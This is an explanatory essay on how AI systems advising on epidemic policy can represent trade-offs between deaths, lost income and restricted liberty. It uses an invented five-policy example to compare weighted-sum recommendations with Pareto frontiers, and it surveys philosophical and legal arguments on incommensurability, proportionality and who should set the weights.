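# Representing incommensurable trade-offs when AI systems advise on public health policy

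## What policy advice has to weigh, and two ways to give it

During an epidemic, a government can slow the disease by closing schools, limiting gatherings, sending workers home or stopping travel. These measures prevent illness and death but reduce people's income and freedom, so officials have to decide how much of one to give up for another. Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether lives, money and liberty can be measured on a single scale, and COVID-19 made the dispute a practical one. AI systems can now advise on these choices, so their designers have to decide how the advice represents the trade-off. An AI adviser can either recommend one policy as best or present several, with the gains and losses from each, and leave the choice to the official.

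Officials usually have to act early and on poor information. Before vaccines or treatments arrive, rules about daily life are often the first tool a government has and sometimes the only one, according to *Public health and social measures during health emergencies*, a World Health Organization (WHO) page. WHO has since published the Decision Navigator, a framework for governments. *A decision framework for effective, equitable and context-specific public health*, from the public health network EMPHNET, describes the problem the Navigator addresses. Officials work under public and political pressure, often with a pathogen nobody understands well, and a measure that is good for health may be bad for the economy, or practical but unfair.

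### Health, income and liberty

Harms to health are the easiest to name. The disease kills some people and makes others ill, sometimes with lasting damage. A strict policy can also harm health. WHO counts domestic violence among the unintended consequences of past measures.

Economic costs include lost wages, unemployment and lower productivity. Missed schooling is only partly an economic cost. A child who misses half a year of school loses something now and may earn less later, but only the lower earnings are a monetary loss.

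Losses of liberty come mainly from restrictions, the legal limits on movement, work, schooling or gathering that a government imposes to slow a disease. These include a night curfew but not advice to wash your hands. The International Commission of Jurists' *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2023) cover freedom of movement, expression, association and peaceful assembly, as well as privacy, which people lose some of when authorities collect personal data to track infections. A tracing app may reduce privacy without keeping anyone at home, so a count of restricted days misses part of what people lose. Closing a workplace takes away both wages and the freedom to go there, but the wages belong under income, and including them under liberty as well would count them twice.

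Lawyers set conditions for limiting liberty as well as weighing it against other harms. Under the International Commission of Jurists' principles, a limit on rights must be temporary, necessary and proportionate, and must serve a specific public health purpose. When limiting movement, the state must choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve that purpose. It may never suspend certain rights. These tests rule out some policies before anyone weighs the trade-offs, but two lawful policies can still differ by thousands of deaths and months of closure.

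### Exchange rates

Weights are exchange rates that convert deaths, lost income and restrictions into one score. Suppose someone would accept €3 million of lost income to prevent one death, and €40 to spare one person one restricted day. Those amounts are the weights for deaths and restricted days. A weighted sum multiplies each outcome by its weight and adds the results. If a policy for a town of 10,000 people leads to 10 deaths, €20 million of lost income and 5 restricted days per person, the deaths count for €30 million and the 50,000 restricted days for €2 million. Adding the lost income gives a score of €52 million. The policy with the lowest score ranks first.

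Economists usually take the weight on deaths from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* gives the example of people who would pay USD 50 on average to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 of them would pay USD 5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is USD 5 million.

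The term "value of a statistical life" is easily misunderstood, and the US Environmental Protection Agency, in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, has proposed replacing it. The figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, whatever the age or income of the people at risk. The agency treats cost-benefit analysis as one input among several, partly because the totals don't show who gains and who loses. Some US environmental laws prohibit such analysis; the EPA cites the air quality standards in the Clean Air Act.

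A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period in worse health, such as two years at half of full health. NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the National Health Service in England, publishes the rate it uses to weigh money against QALYs. For years a medicine normally had to cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE says openly that the government set it.

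A uniform VSL counts every death equally, while a uniform value per life year gives more weight to a young person's death than to an old person's. The OECD warns that the two can lead to conflicting recommendations when a policy mainly affects the very young or the very old. An epidemic that kills mostly old people is such a case. Neither unit puts a price on a day lived under restrictions.

### Five policies for one epidemic

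In an invented example, a country of 10 million people faces a six-month epidemic. Its government can choose among five policies, and its forecasters have estimated three numbers for each.

| Policy | Deaths | Income loss | Restricted days per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | €8 billion | 0 |
| B | 7,000 | €14 billion | 30 |
| C | 3,000 | €22 billion | 90 |
| D | 8,000 | €18 billion | 60 |
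| E | 10,000 | €12 billion | 15 |

(Policy A has no restrictions and still costs €8 billion, because sick people can't work and frightened people stay out of the shops.)

Policy B leads to 1,000 fewer deaths, €4 billion less lost income and 30 fewer restricted days per person than policy D. D is therefore dominated, which means that another policy is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Anyone who wants fewer deaths, more income and more freedom can rule out D without deciding how much weight to give each.

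No policy dominates any of the other four. C has the fewest deaths, and A has the smallest income loss and no restrictions. B has fewer deaths than A or E, with a smaller income loss and less restriction of liberty than C. E has fewer deaths than A and a smaller income loss than B. A, B, C and E therefore form the Pareto frontier, the set of available policies that no other available policy dominates. *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) explains that on the frontier, you can't improve one objective without hampering another.

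The frontier depends on which columns the table has. If D keeps primary schools open and B closes them, adding a column for lost schooling puts D back on the frontier.

A single recommendation names one policy as best, for instance "adopt B". To make one, the adviser has to weight the outcomes, which includes deciding whether saving another 4,000 lives by moving from B to C justifies €8 billion in costs and 60 more restricted days for everybody. An official who hears only "adopt B" may never learn that the adviser made this judgment.

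Advice in the form of a frontier leaves out D and lists the other four options with their numbers, without recommending one. The official can then see that moving from A to E saves 2,000 lives for €4 billion and 15 restricted days per person, and that moving from E to B saves 3,000 more for another €2 billion and 15 more days.

Reymond and colleagues think it is better to compute the frontier than to have an expert build a single metric beforehand. They describe building the metric as slow, costly and error-prone, and the decision-maker may never find out about a policy that would have suited them better. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) points out that engineers usually treat the frontier as an early step that removes dominated options, without claiming that it determines what to do next.

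Wang's example is a study of liver transplants in the United States by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues. They simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver may travel, and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance for each. They plotted the frontier and left policymakers to choose a rule from it. But each of those rules, once adopted, produces a single ranking of patients whenever a liver becomes available. One system can therefore give both forms of advice, with a frontier for the people who choose the rule and a single recommendation each time the rule is applied.

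### Uncertainty, disagreement and incommensurable options

Suppose the official has narrowed the options to B and C but can't choose between them. This could happen for at least three different reasons, which people often confuse.

One is uncertainty about outcomes. The 3,000 deaths under C are a forecast, and the true number might be 1,500 or 6,000. Better data and models help reduce this uncertainty. It also makes it harder to tell which options are on the frontier. If B could lead to 9,000 deaths, we can't be certain that B is better than D.

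People can also disagree with each other. A restaurant owner may rank B above C while someone with a transplanted kidney ranks C above B. Both may be sure of their ranking, and they could agree on every number in the table. A better forecast would not resolve their disagreement, but a vote or a negotiation might.

Even if the forecasts are certain and one minister decides alone, the minister may find that neither B nor C is better. One way to test whether they are equally good is to imagine a slightly better C that leads to 2,990 deaths instead of 3,000. If B and C were equally good, this improved C would be better than B. If the minister still can't say that it is, then B and C are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. A coin toss would be a fine way to choose between equally good options, but here it seems a poor way to decide about 4,000 lives.

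Wang uses a thought experiment to distinguish incommensurability from disagreement. In it, all experts in ethics agree, with full certainty, on which values matter and that no single set of precise weights is correct. Some choices remain hard even though the experts have nothing left to dispute or find out.

Such experts would agree on a range of permissible weights, the weights that a reasonable decision-maker could adopt. Perhaps anything from €2 million to €8 million per death avoided is reasonable and €500 is not. Wang borrows an image from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which each permissible ranking is a member of a jury. B is better than C if every juror prefers it, and the two are incommensurable if some jurors prefer B and others prefer C. One person can see several rankings as permissible, so a minister can face this problem alone.

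Wang shows that two policies on the frontier may be incommensurable or equally good, or one may be plainly better than the other, and we can't tell which from their place on the frontier. Suppose the table also had a policy F, with 2,999 deaths, €60 billion of lost income and 180 restricted days per person. F would be on the frontier because no other policy has so few deaths, but hardly anyone would hesitate between C and F.

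Writers use "incommensurable" in two ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, would reserve it for values that lack a common unit of measurement. In that sense, human life and money may be incommensurable while a choice between two policies is still easy, because options can be ranked without a common unit. Saving 4,000 lives by cancelling one concert is better than not saving them, and we can see this without putting a price on each life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to the options themselves, when neither is better and they are not equally good, and so does Wang. This second usage is more useful for policy advice because officials choose between policies, not abstract values.

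### Kinds of AI adviser

Some AI advisers are optimisers attached to an epidemic model. They test many policies in a simulated epidemic and keep either the one with the best score or the whole frontier. Reymond and colleagues built one on a model of the first Belgian COVID-19 wave. It adjusts school, work and leisure contacts week by week, and measures the burden on society by the contacts people miss. Other advisers are language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions or act as agents. An official might ask one whether to close the schools. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026), several language models exchange information and jointly adjust travel between regions of a simulated country. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) also puts language models in charge of policy. *EpiWorld* (Memon,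 Su and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches by having a language model propose measures and a second model, trained on past epidemics, predict their effects. The user sets the goal in advance, such as the fewest hospitalisations, and health authorities make the final decision.

These designs need different kinds of evidence. An optimiser either has weights that researchers can read in its scoring formula or has none and returns a frontier, so they need to study which policies come out of the simulation. A language model has no such formula to inspect. Its output can describe a choice as hard, but Wang doubts that its internal processing amounts to weighing anything, and researchers have to infer its trade-offs from its answers to many test cases. For a combined system, they need to examine both the stated goal and the measures that the language model proposes. Cost-benefit studies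 and public surveys provide evidence about where any adviser's weights could come from. Experiments with people who receive advice and the record of governments provide evidence about whether officials decide differently when they get a frontier instead of a single recommendation.

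## Philosophical arguments about ranking lives, income and liberty

The test with a slightly better version of policy C is a short form of the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz gave the best-known version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar argument about preferences to R. Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited Howard Raiffa. If the argument succeeds, some pairs of policies are not equally good even though neither is better. An adviser that named one of them as best would then be making a false claim.

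### The argument step by step

Policy C leads to 3,000 deaths where policy B leads to 7,000, but it costs more income and liberty. Let C+ be a policy exactly like C except that 100 fewer people die. In the form that Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives it, the argument has three premises:

1. C is neither better nor worse than B.
2. C+ is better than C.
3. C+ is not better than B.

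B and C are therefore not equally good, because if they were, C+ would also be better than B. So none of the three ordinary relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

Chang points out that "better" must mean better in some respect. C is better than B for hospitals but worse for restaurants. The relevant respect here is the country's overall good, which may be just a list of everything that counts.

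The argument conflicts with exact weights. Suppose a restricted day counts for €40. In a country of 10 million, moving from B to C costs €8 billion in income and adds 600 million restricted days, which count for another €24 billion. The total is €32 billion for 4,000 deaths avoided, or €8 million each. An official whose weight on a death is exactly €8 million finds B and C equally good. C+ avoids 4,100 deaths for the same total, or about €7.8 million each, so this official must prefer C+ to B. Anyone who accepts premises 1 and 3 therefore denies that their own weight is that exact.

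The inference also relies on transitivity, the rule that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument proves nothing unless we already have a reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness, the rule that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. That is a fair point about the logic, but policy advice gives us such a reason. An adviser can still rule out some policies with an incomplete ranking, but may find that every policy loses to another if the rankings run in a circle.

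### What the argument might show

Perhaps one policy is better and we just don't know which, as the people Chang calls epistemicists believe. They would say that the minister isn't entitled to assert premises 1 and 3, only to say "I can't tell". Chang replies that you can know that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee, and nobody can correct you. But no minister has such authority over whether 4,000 lives justify 60 more days of closure, and Chang grants that a sceptic could accept the point about drinks and resist it elsewhere.

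Chang's more abstract reply carries over better. Imagine a version of C with no deaths, which is better than B, and then versions with one more death each, up to 7,000, at which point C is plainly worse. Suppose that a difference of two deaths can't turn a policy from better than B into worse than B. Then some version in the middle is neither better nor worse than B. It can't be exactly as good as B, because one death fewer would make it better and one death more would make it worse. A believer in exact weights will reject the supposition, since at €8 million per death the switch comes at exactly 3,000 deaths. The believer then needs to explain why the true figure is €8 million and not €7.9 million, and how anyone could find out. If epistemicists are right, a frontier is a list of policies the adviser hasn't yet managed to rank, and a well-informed adviser should give one recommendation with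 a stated chance of being wrong.

Raz concluded instead that options meeting this test are incomparable, so no amount of study would reveal how they compare. Andersson and Herlitz reprint his statement of the test in *Value Incommensurability* (2022). What an official may then do depends on the theory of choice. If a choice must be at least as good as every other option, neither B nor C qualifies, and the official may choose neither. The economist Amartya Sen's weaker standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also sets out, requires only that no other option be better, and both pass. Raz held that reason supports either choice. Luttens, van Hees and Jitendranath likewise argued in 2025 that small-improvement arguments need not show any obstacle to rational choice. An adviser built on Raz's view should return both policies. It could still pick one if asked, but should not call that one the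 best.

Chang objects that the failure of the three ordinary relations shows incomparability, as Raz concludes, only if there are no other relations, and proposes a fourth, "on a par". To argue for it, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo and imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. If one small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. By the same reasoning, a version of C with 7,000 deaths is plainly worse than B, and small changes lead from that version back to C, so B and C are comparable too.

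This argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap, and several philosophers have criticized it on that or similar grounds. Parity has a distinctive consequence for advice. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so create a reason that was not there before. For example, a government could commit itself to keeping schools open and treat that commitment as a reason in later decisions. An adviser can show the government that its options are on a par, but only the government can make the commitment.

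In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, John Broome argues that "better" is vague in the same way as "redder", so his explanation needs no new relation. If we compare a reddish orange with colours running from pure red to bluish purple, the reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples definitely aren't. For some colours in between, there is no definite answer because "redder" is vague. Similarly, we can make "better" exact in many ways, each of which ranks B and C. C is definitely better than B only if it is better on every exact version.

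Broome once supported this with a "collapsing principle", under which Y is definitely better than X if X is definitely not better than Y and it isn't definite that Y is not better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample, which Broome now accepts. Elson prefers large countries for holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle leads to a contradiction, because comparing France with Ireland makes France definitely large, while comparing it with China makes it definitely not large.

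Broome's remaining argument is that the case for C over B surely gets stronger as the death toll under C falls from 4,000 to 1,000. Vagueness explains this, because as the toll falls, C is better than B on more and more of the exact versions of "better". If the two policies were incomparable over that whole range, nothing would change until the end of it.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, get the same gradation without vagueness. They imagine a jury in which each juror represents a ranking produced by some permissible weights, and we can measure how far the jurors agree. Suppose permissible weights are spread evenly from €5 million to €12 million per death, with a restricted day fixed at €40. C beats B for every weight above €8 million, which is 57% of the range, and C+ beats B for 60%. A version of C with only 1,000 deaths would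 beat B for 95%, and Hájek and Rabinowicz would call it "almost better" than B.

An official could use that last figure, but with care. The percentages assume that the weights are spread evenly, and a different spread would change them. The 57% also isn't enough to justify recommending C, because picking the option that most permissible rankings favour is itself a rule for settling the trade-off, and someone has to choose that rule. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that the account has serious drawbacks in population ethics. That dispute concerns how many people should exist, which an official choosing between B and C doesn't have to settle.

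Whether "better" is vague, as Broome argues, or several rankings are permissible, as Hájek and Rabinowicz argue, hardly affects the adviser's calculations, and Hájek and Rabinowicz say that defenders of vagueness could use their model too. It does affect what the adviser may tell the official, because choosing B and choosing C are both definitely all right if several rankings are permissible, but neither is if "better" is vague. Both views could also be true at once. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness excludes incommensurability, and the range of permissible weights may well have vague limits, since it's hard to see why €12 million would be permissible but €12.1 million wouldn't.

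### The case for putting everything on one scale

Economists often reply that officials set an exchange rate between lives, income and liberty even if they don't admit it, so they should state the rate and defend it. A government that chooses B over C, for example, has declined to spend €2 million and impose 150,000 restricted days to avoid each extra death.

The reply is partly right. If a restricted day is valued at €40, choosing B from the whole table is consistent with any weight between €3.6 million and €8 million per death. Below that range A would score best, and above it C would. The choice therefore rules out many weights but doesn't reveal a single one, and the government may not have one. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that an AI system forced to act on one policy from a frontier must use an implicit weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human judgment each time.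 Spizzirri rejects human judgment because it doesn't scale. That may be true for a system making thousands of decisions an hour, but a cabinet deciding every two weeks whether to close schools can make the judgment each time.

Some people think that refusing to price a life is part of valuing it properly. Raz made a similar claim about companionship. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thought that anyone who saw companionship and money as exchangeable was not capable of companionship in the full sense. Chang, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, responds with comparisons that institutions can't avoid, such as whether a government has spent enough on rescuing sailors from a sunken submarine. Health ministries have to make such comparisons every year when they set a budget, and indignation, though a reasonable response to the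 offer Raz describes, doesn't help them decide how many ventilators to buy.

A more serious worry is that inconsistent rates waste lives. Suppose a health ministry pays for hospital ventilation at €10 million per death avoided, while a transport ministry rejects air filters for trains at €6 million. Both decisions fall within the permissible range of €5 million to €12 million. But moving €60 million from the hospitals to the trains would give up 6 avoided deaths and gain 10, so four more people would live at no extra cost, provided the two measures don't differ in any other way that matters. The combined package is therefore dominated, even though each ministry's choice was defensible.

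This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't establish which rate to use, since the waste disappears whether both ministries use €7 million or both use €11 million. A frontier can also remove the waste if the adviser computes it over packages of measures rather than separately for each ministry. Advisers that serve one department at a time will miss the waste, whatever form their advice takes.

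The same problem can arise over time. Broome illustrates it with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose, in wartime France, between caring for a mother who needed him and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain, then the next day takes a more dangerous one, the only one left. Neither choice seems wrong, yet he could have had the safer passage.

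A cabinet could face the same problem as the student. On Monday it chooses B over C+. By Friday C+ is no longer available, and the cabinet switches from B to C. One hundred more people die than under C+, and nobody gains anything. If someone then offers to restore C+ for a fee, the cabinet should pay, even though it could have had C+ for free on Monday. Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, and many take it to show that a rational agent must be able to rank all options.

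*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the conclusion isn't a theorem, because it rests on substantive assumptions that may be false. The cabinet example assumes that on Friday the ministers give no weight to what they turned down on Monday. If they instead followed a rule never to move to a policy worse than one they had already rejected, they would stay with B. The rule is awkward because it makes Friday's decision depend on an option that no longer exists. In this case, though, the ministers lose nothing by following it, since B is no worse than C.

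Other protections are weaker. Broome once relied on people's tendency to stick to their intentions, but later judged that this offers little protection, because reconsidering is perfectly rational. Chang's commitments help only if the government makes one. Broome now answers that, if the comparison is vague, one of the choices is definitely a mistake. If a restricted day is valued at €40, Monday's choice makes sense only if a death counts for no more than about €7.8 million, and Friday's only if it counts for at least €8 million. No single weight supports both, so one of the decisions was wrong, even if nothing determines which one.

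An adviser can therefore work with an incomplete ranking if it keeps a record of earlier options. If it computes a new frontier every week and discards the old ones, it can't warn policymakers that they are about to choose something worse than an option they already gave up. The record should also show when a policy changed because the forecasts did, since that is not the same problem. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also deny that rational agents must rank everything. They argue that engineers can build tool-like AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent without adding up to one overall score. Wang raises a separate doubt about computation, which is whether systems built as optimisers can recognise incommensurable options at all.

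### Liberty as a cost and as a limit

So far liberty has been a column in the table, with a restricted day counted as €40. Many people think this misdescribes liberty. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), distinguished between treating rights as goals to promote and treating them as "side constraints" on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. A constraint determines whether a policy is eligible, rather than adding to its score.

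A constraint protecting liberty can be narrow, like a ban on holding people without a hearing, and leave everything else open to trade. This differs from saying that liberty always outweighs health. The philosopher James Griffin used the word "trumping" for cases where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. If liberty trumped health, which hardly anyone believes, policy A would win with its 12,000 deaths, even against a policy that saved 9,000 of those people for one restricted day each.

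An adviser has to check which policies are legal before it removes dominated ones, because ruling out one policy can put another on the frontier. If the law allows at most 60 restricted days in six months, C drops out, and A, B and E remain. Suppose instead that B relies on police entering homes without a warrant, which the constitution forbids. B then drops out and D joins the frontier, because only B dominated it. An adviser that removed dominated policies before checking legality would never show D to anyone.

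If lawful restrictions still count as a burden, the liberty column stays in the comparison. If they don't, because people have lost nothing they had a right to, only deaths and income are left to weigh. In this example the same four policies stay on the frontier either way, but the recommendation for a given official can change. An official who values preventing a death at €5 million gets B when a restricted day counts for €40, and C when it counts for nothing. Counting it for nothing seems wrong, because people who spend three months at home lose something even when the restriction is legal.

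To decide whether a measure that limits rights is justified, courts in Canada, Germany and many other countries ask a series of questions about necessity and proportionality. The Supreme Court of Canada set out an influential version in *R v Oakes* (1986). Once a court accepts that the measure has a legitimate aim and helps to achieve it, the court asks whether a less restrictive measure would work as well and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

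The question about less restrictive measures resembles a test for dominance, because it compares policies that achieve the same aim. The result depends on how the government defines that aim. If the aim is to keep deaths at or below 8,000, then B, C and D all succeed, but B restricts people least, so C and D fail the test. If the aim is to keep deaths below 4,000, only C succeeds, so it passes. Whoever sets the target therefore makes most of the trade-off between B and C, even though the choice of target may look like a technical detail.

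The question about burden and benefit, which lawyers call proportionality in the narrow sense, openly reintroduces the exchange rate. In a 1988 US case about interstate commerce, Justice Antonin Scalia compared this sort of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Courts can still do it because they don't have to rank the options. They ask whether the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit, which roughly means asking whether any permissible weights would justify it. Policy F, which saved one more life than C for another €38 billion and 90 more days at home, would fail. B and C would probably both pass, and the court would leave the choice between them to the government.

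Defenders of constraints usually allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. Once they say how many lives are enough, they too have set an exchange rate, though it applies only at the threshold. Liberty also comes in different kinds. Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern debate to a 1958 lecture in which Isaiah Berlin suggested that these kinds may clash without a common measure. If Berlin was right, a single column of restricted days hides trade-offs between liberties, such as privacy against movement with a tracing app, that are of the same kind as the trade-off between deaths and income. Separate columns would show them but would usually lengthen the frontier.

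### Who may set the weights

Even if exact weights were defensible, somebody would have to choose them. Proponents of the democratic argument think elected officials should make this value judgment and advisers should only supply the facts. Knowing how a virus spreads doesn't make anyone an authority on how many days of schooling a life is worth, and voters can't remove an epidemiologist or a piece of software as they can a minister.

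Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007) gives the idea a practical form by contrasting the issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice to one preferred option, with the honest broker, who widens or clarifies the range of options and leaves the decision to others. A single recommendation is close to advocacy, and a frontier is close to honest brokering. Pielke objects to advocacy that passes for neutral science, not to open advocacy. An AI adviser that recommends B without showing its weights would be an example of the former.

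Advisers may not be able to keep values out of their advice. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep values out of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 accepts that the evidence supports 0.8, and so still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept that.

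Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that scientists make value judgments as early as when they classify their data. She examined dioxin studies in which pathologists had to judge whether slides of rat livers showed cancer, and some slides were borderline. Calling more borderline slides cancerous makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, and calling fewer cancerous makes them more likely to permit a harmful one. Douglas later argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, given the consequences of error, but must never replace evidence.

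The estimate of 7,000 deaths under policy B depends on decisions like these. A modeller has to choose whether to include people who die because a hospital postponed their operation, whether to stop counting after six months, and whether to report the average forecast or a pessimistic one. Someone also chose the five policies and the three columns. The frontier depends on all these judgments, and an official can't undo them by picking a different point on it.

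Recommending B is still more intrusive than presenting the frontier, because the adviser has made every judgment behind the frontier and has also decided what a death is worth. Elected officials have a stronger claim to make that last judgment than any of the others. The others are harder to hand over, because no cabinet can vote on every modelling assumption, but an adviser can list the few that would change which policies are on the frontier.

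Tan and colleagues think that the standards for an AI system should fit its social role and that the people it affects should agree on them. The permissible range of weights is a natural candidate for such agreement. The range of €5 million to €12 million used above was invented, and a narrower one would have turned some hard choices into easy ones. An adviser that sets its own range therefore makes much of the decision itself. A parliament could instead publish the range in advance, much as the British government sets the threshold that NICE applies to medicines. The adviser would then report which policies are best for at least some weights within that range.

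## What a recommendation and a frontier compute

To recommend one of the five policies in the invented epidemic, an adviser would usually compute a weighted sum. Write v for the value of avoiding one death and r for the value of sparing one person one restricted day. Then

score = v × deaths + income loss + r × restricted person-days

and the adviser recommends the policy with the lowest score. In a country of 10 million, B's 30 restricted days per person come to 300 million person-days, so each extra euro on r adds €0.3 billion to B's score. It adds €0.9 billion to C's score and nothing to A's. With v at €3 million, the scores in billions of euros are:

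| Policy | Deaths and income loss | Score if r = €5 | Score if r = €10 | Score if r = €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| B | 35 | 36.5 | 38 | 47 |
| C | 31 | 35.5 | 40 | 67 |
| D | 42 | 45 | 48 | 66 |
| E | 42 | 42.75 | 43.5 | 48 |

C wins at €5, B at €10 and A at €40, although the forecasts are the same in every column. With v at €3 million, C wins if r is below about €6.67, B wins between €6.67 and €30, and A wins above €30. B and C tie at the lower threshold, where 35 + 0.3r equals 31 + 0.9r, and A and B tie at the upper one.

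### Why policy E never wins

E is on the frontier, but no choice of v and r gives it the best score. The average of A's and B's outcomes is 9,500 deaths, €11 billion of lost income and 15 restricted days, which is better than E on deaths and income and the same on restricted days. Whatever the weights, the average of A's and B's scores is therefore lower than E's score, so at least one of the two beats E.

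Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, calls a point like E "unsupported", meaning it is on the frontier but no weighted sum selects it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) points out that trying more weights doesn't help. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions, and that they find only the two ends of a frontier that bows toward worse outcomes.

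The problem disappears if the halfway points are real options. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studied systems that make many small decisions, such as which videos to promote, and may select each item with some probability. For these systems, varying a single weight between profit and welfare traces the whole frontier. In a test on about 40,000 videos promoted on YouTube, the researchers found that average quality could rise substantially with almost no loss of engagement.

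A government can't mix A and B so easily. If it tosses a coin, the expected number of deaths is 9,500, but the country ends up with either 12,000 or 7,000. It could apply A in half the provinces and B in the other half, but infected people would travel between them.

A reasonable minister might prefer E. Suppose the minister thinks people can tolerate two weeks of restrictions but that a month does real damage. The minister might then value the national loss at €1 billion for 15 days, €9 billion for 30 days and €40 billion for 90 days. At €3 million per death, the total loss is €44 billion for both A and B and €71 billion for C, while E has the lowest total at €43 billion. A formula with one fixed r can't represent this view.

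*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) argues that once someone has fixed the weights and a utility function for each goal, the overall measure should be a linear combination of those functions. The minister can accept that, because a utility function can treat each additional restricted day as worse than the last. The problem is adding up raw days, which treats the thirtieth as no worse than the first.

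### Caps and targets

The constraint method, which minimises one outcome while capping the others, can find E. If the adviser minimises income loss with deaths capped at 10,000, A exceeds the cap and E has the smallest income loss of the remaining options. With a cap of 7,000 the answer is B, with 3,000 it is C, and with no cap it is A. Varying the cap on deaths therefore recovers the whole frontier in this example.

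The method finds no policy if an official asks for at most 5,000 deaths and at most €20 billion of lost income, because none meets both limits. It can also return a dominated policy that ties with a better one on the outcome being minimised. Ceyhan describes a version that breaks such ties by adding a tiny amount of each of the other outcomes to the one being minimised. The method needs more computing than a weighted sum, according to *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), though the difference hardly matters with five policies.

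A cap also contains a crude trade-off. Lowering the cap on deaths from 10,000 to 9,999 changes the recommendation from E to B, which costs another €2 billion and adds 15 restricted days per person.

Ceyhan also describes a method in which the official sets a target for each outcome and the computer looks for the policy whose worst miss is smallest. Suppose the targets are 9,000 deaths, €11 billion and 10 restricted days, and the official regards misses of 1,000 deaths, €1 billion and 5 days as equally large. Policy E misses every target by one of these units. A misses on deaths by three and B misses on restricted days by four, so the computer recommends E. A single recommendation therefore needn't come from a weighted sum, but the official still has to say how many deaths count as much as five restricted days.

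### Wang's argument about hard choices

A weighted sum can convert criteria in different units, such as those that *Ethics2vec* (2025) calls incommensurable. Wang argues that neither a weighted sum nor a frontier can deal with incommensurable options.

A weighted sum either ranks two policies or declares them tied. At €3 million and €6.67, it ties B and C. If a small improvement to C wouldn't make the minister prefer C, the adviser would misdescribe the minister's problem by reporting the two policies as "equally good".

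A frontier keeps both policies on the list, but it also keeps C and F, even though choosing between them is easy, and options that are equally good. In Wang's example, a basket of 3 apples and 4 oranges and one of 1 apple and 7 oranges are both on the frontier, whether a shopper finds them equally good or incommensurable. Wang adds that no later step in the usual procedure recovers this distinction. An even spread of a system's probabilities over the options doesn't show that they are incommensurable, because it could also come from uncertainty or a tie.

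Wang thinks this matters for three reasons. If our values permit a range of weights, a system with one exact set of weights is not aligned with them. We might also distrust a decision-maker that never found a choice hard, as we would distrust Sartre's student if he had felt no difficulty. Finally, hard choices are poor evidence of values, since a person who picked one option may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it only after long thought. Wang concedes that people have been happy to use ordinary software even though it has never recognised hard choices.

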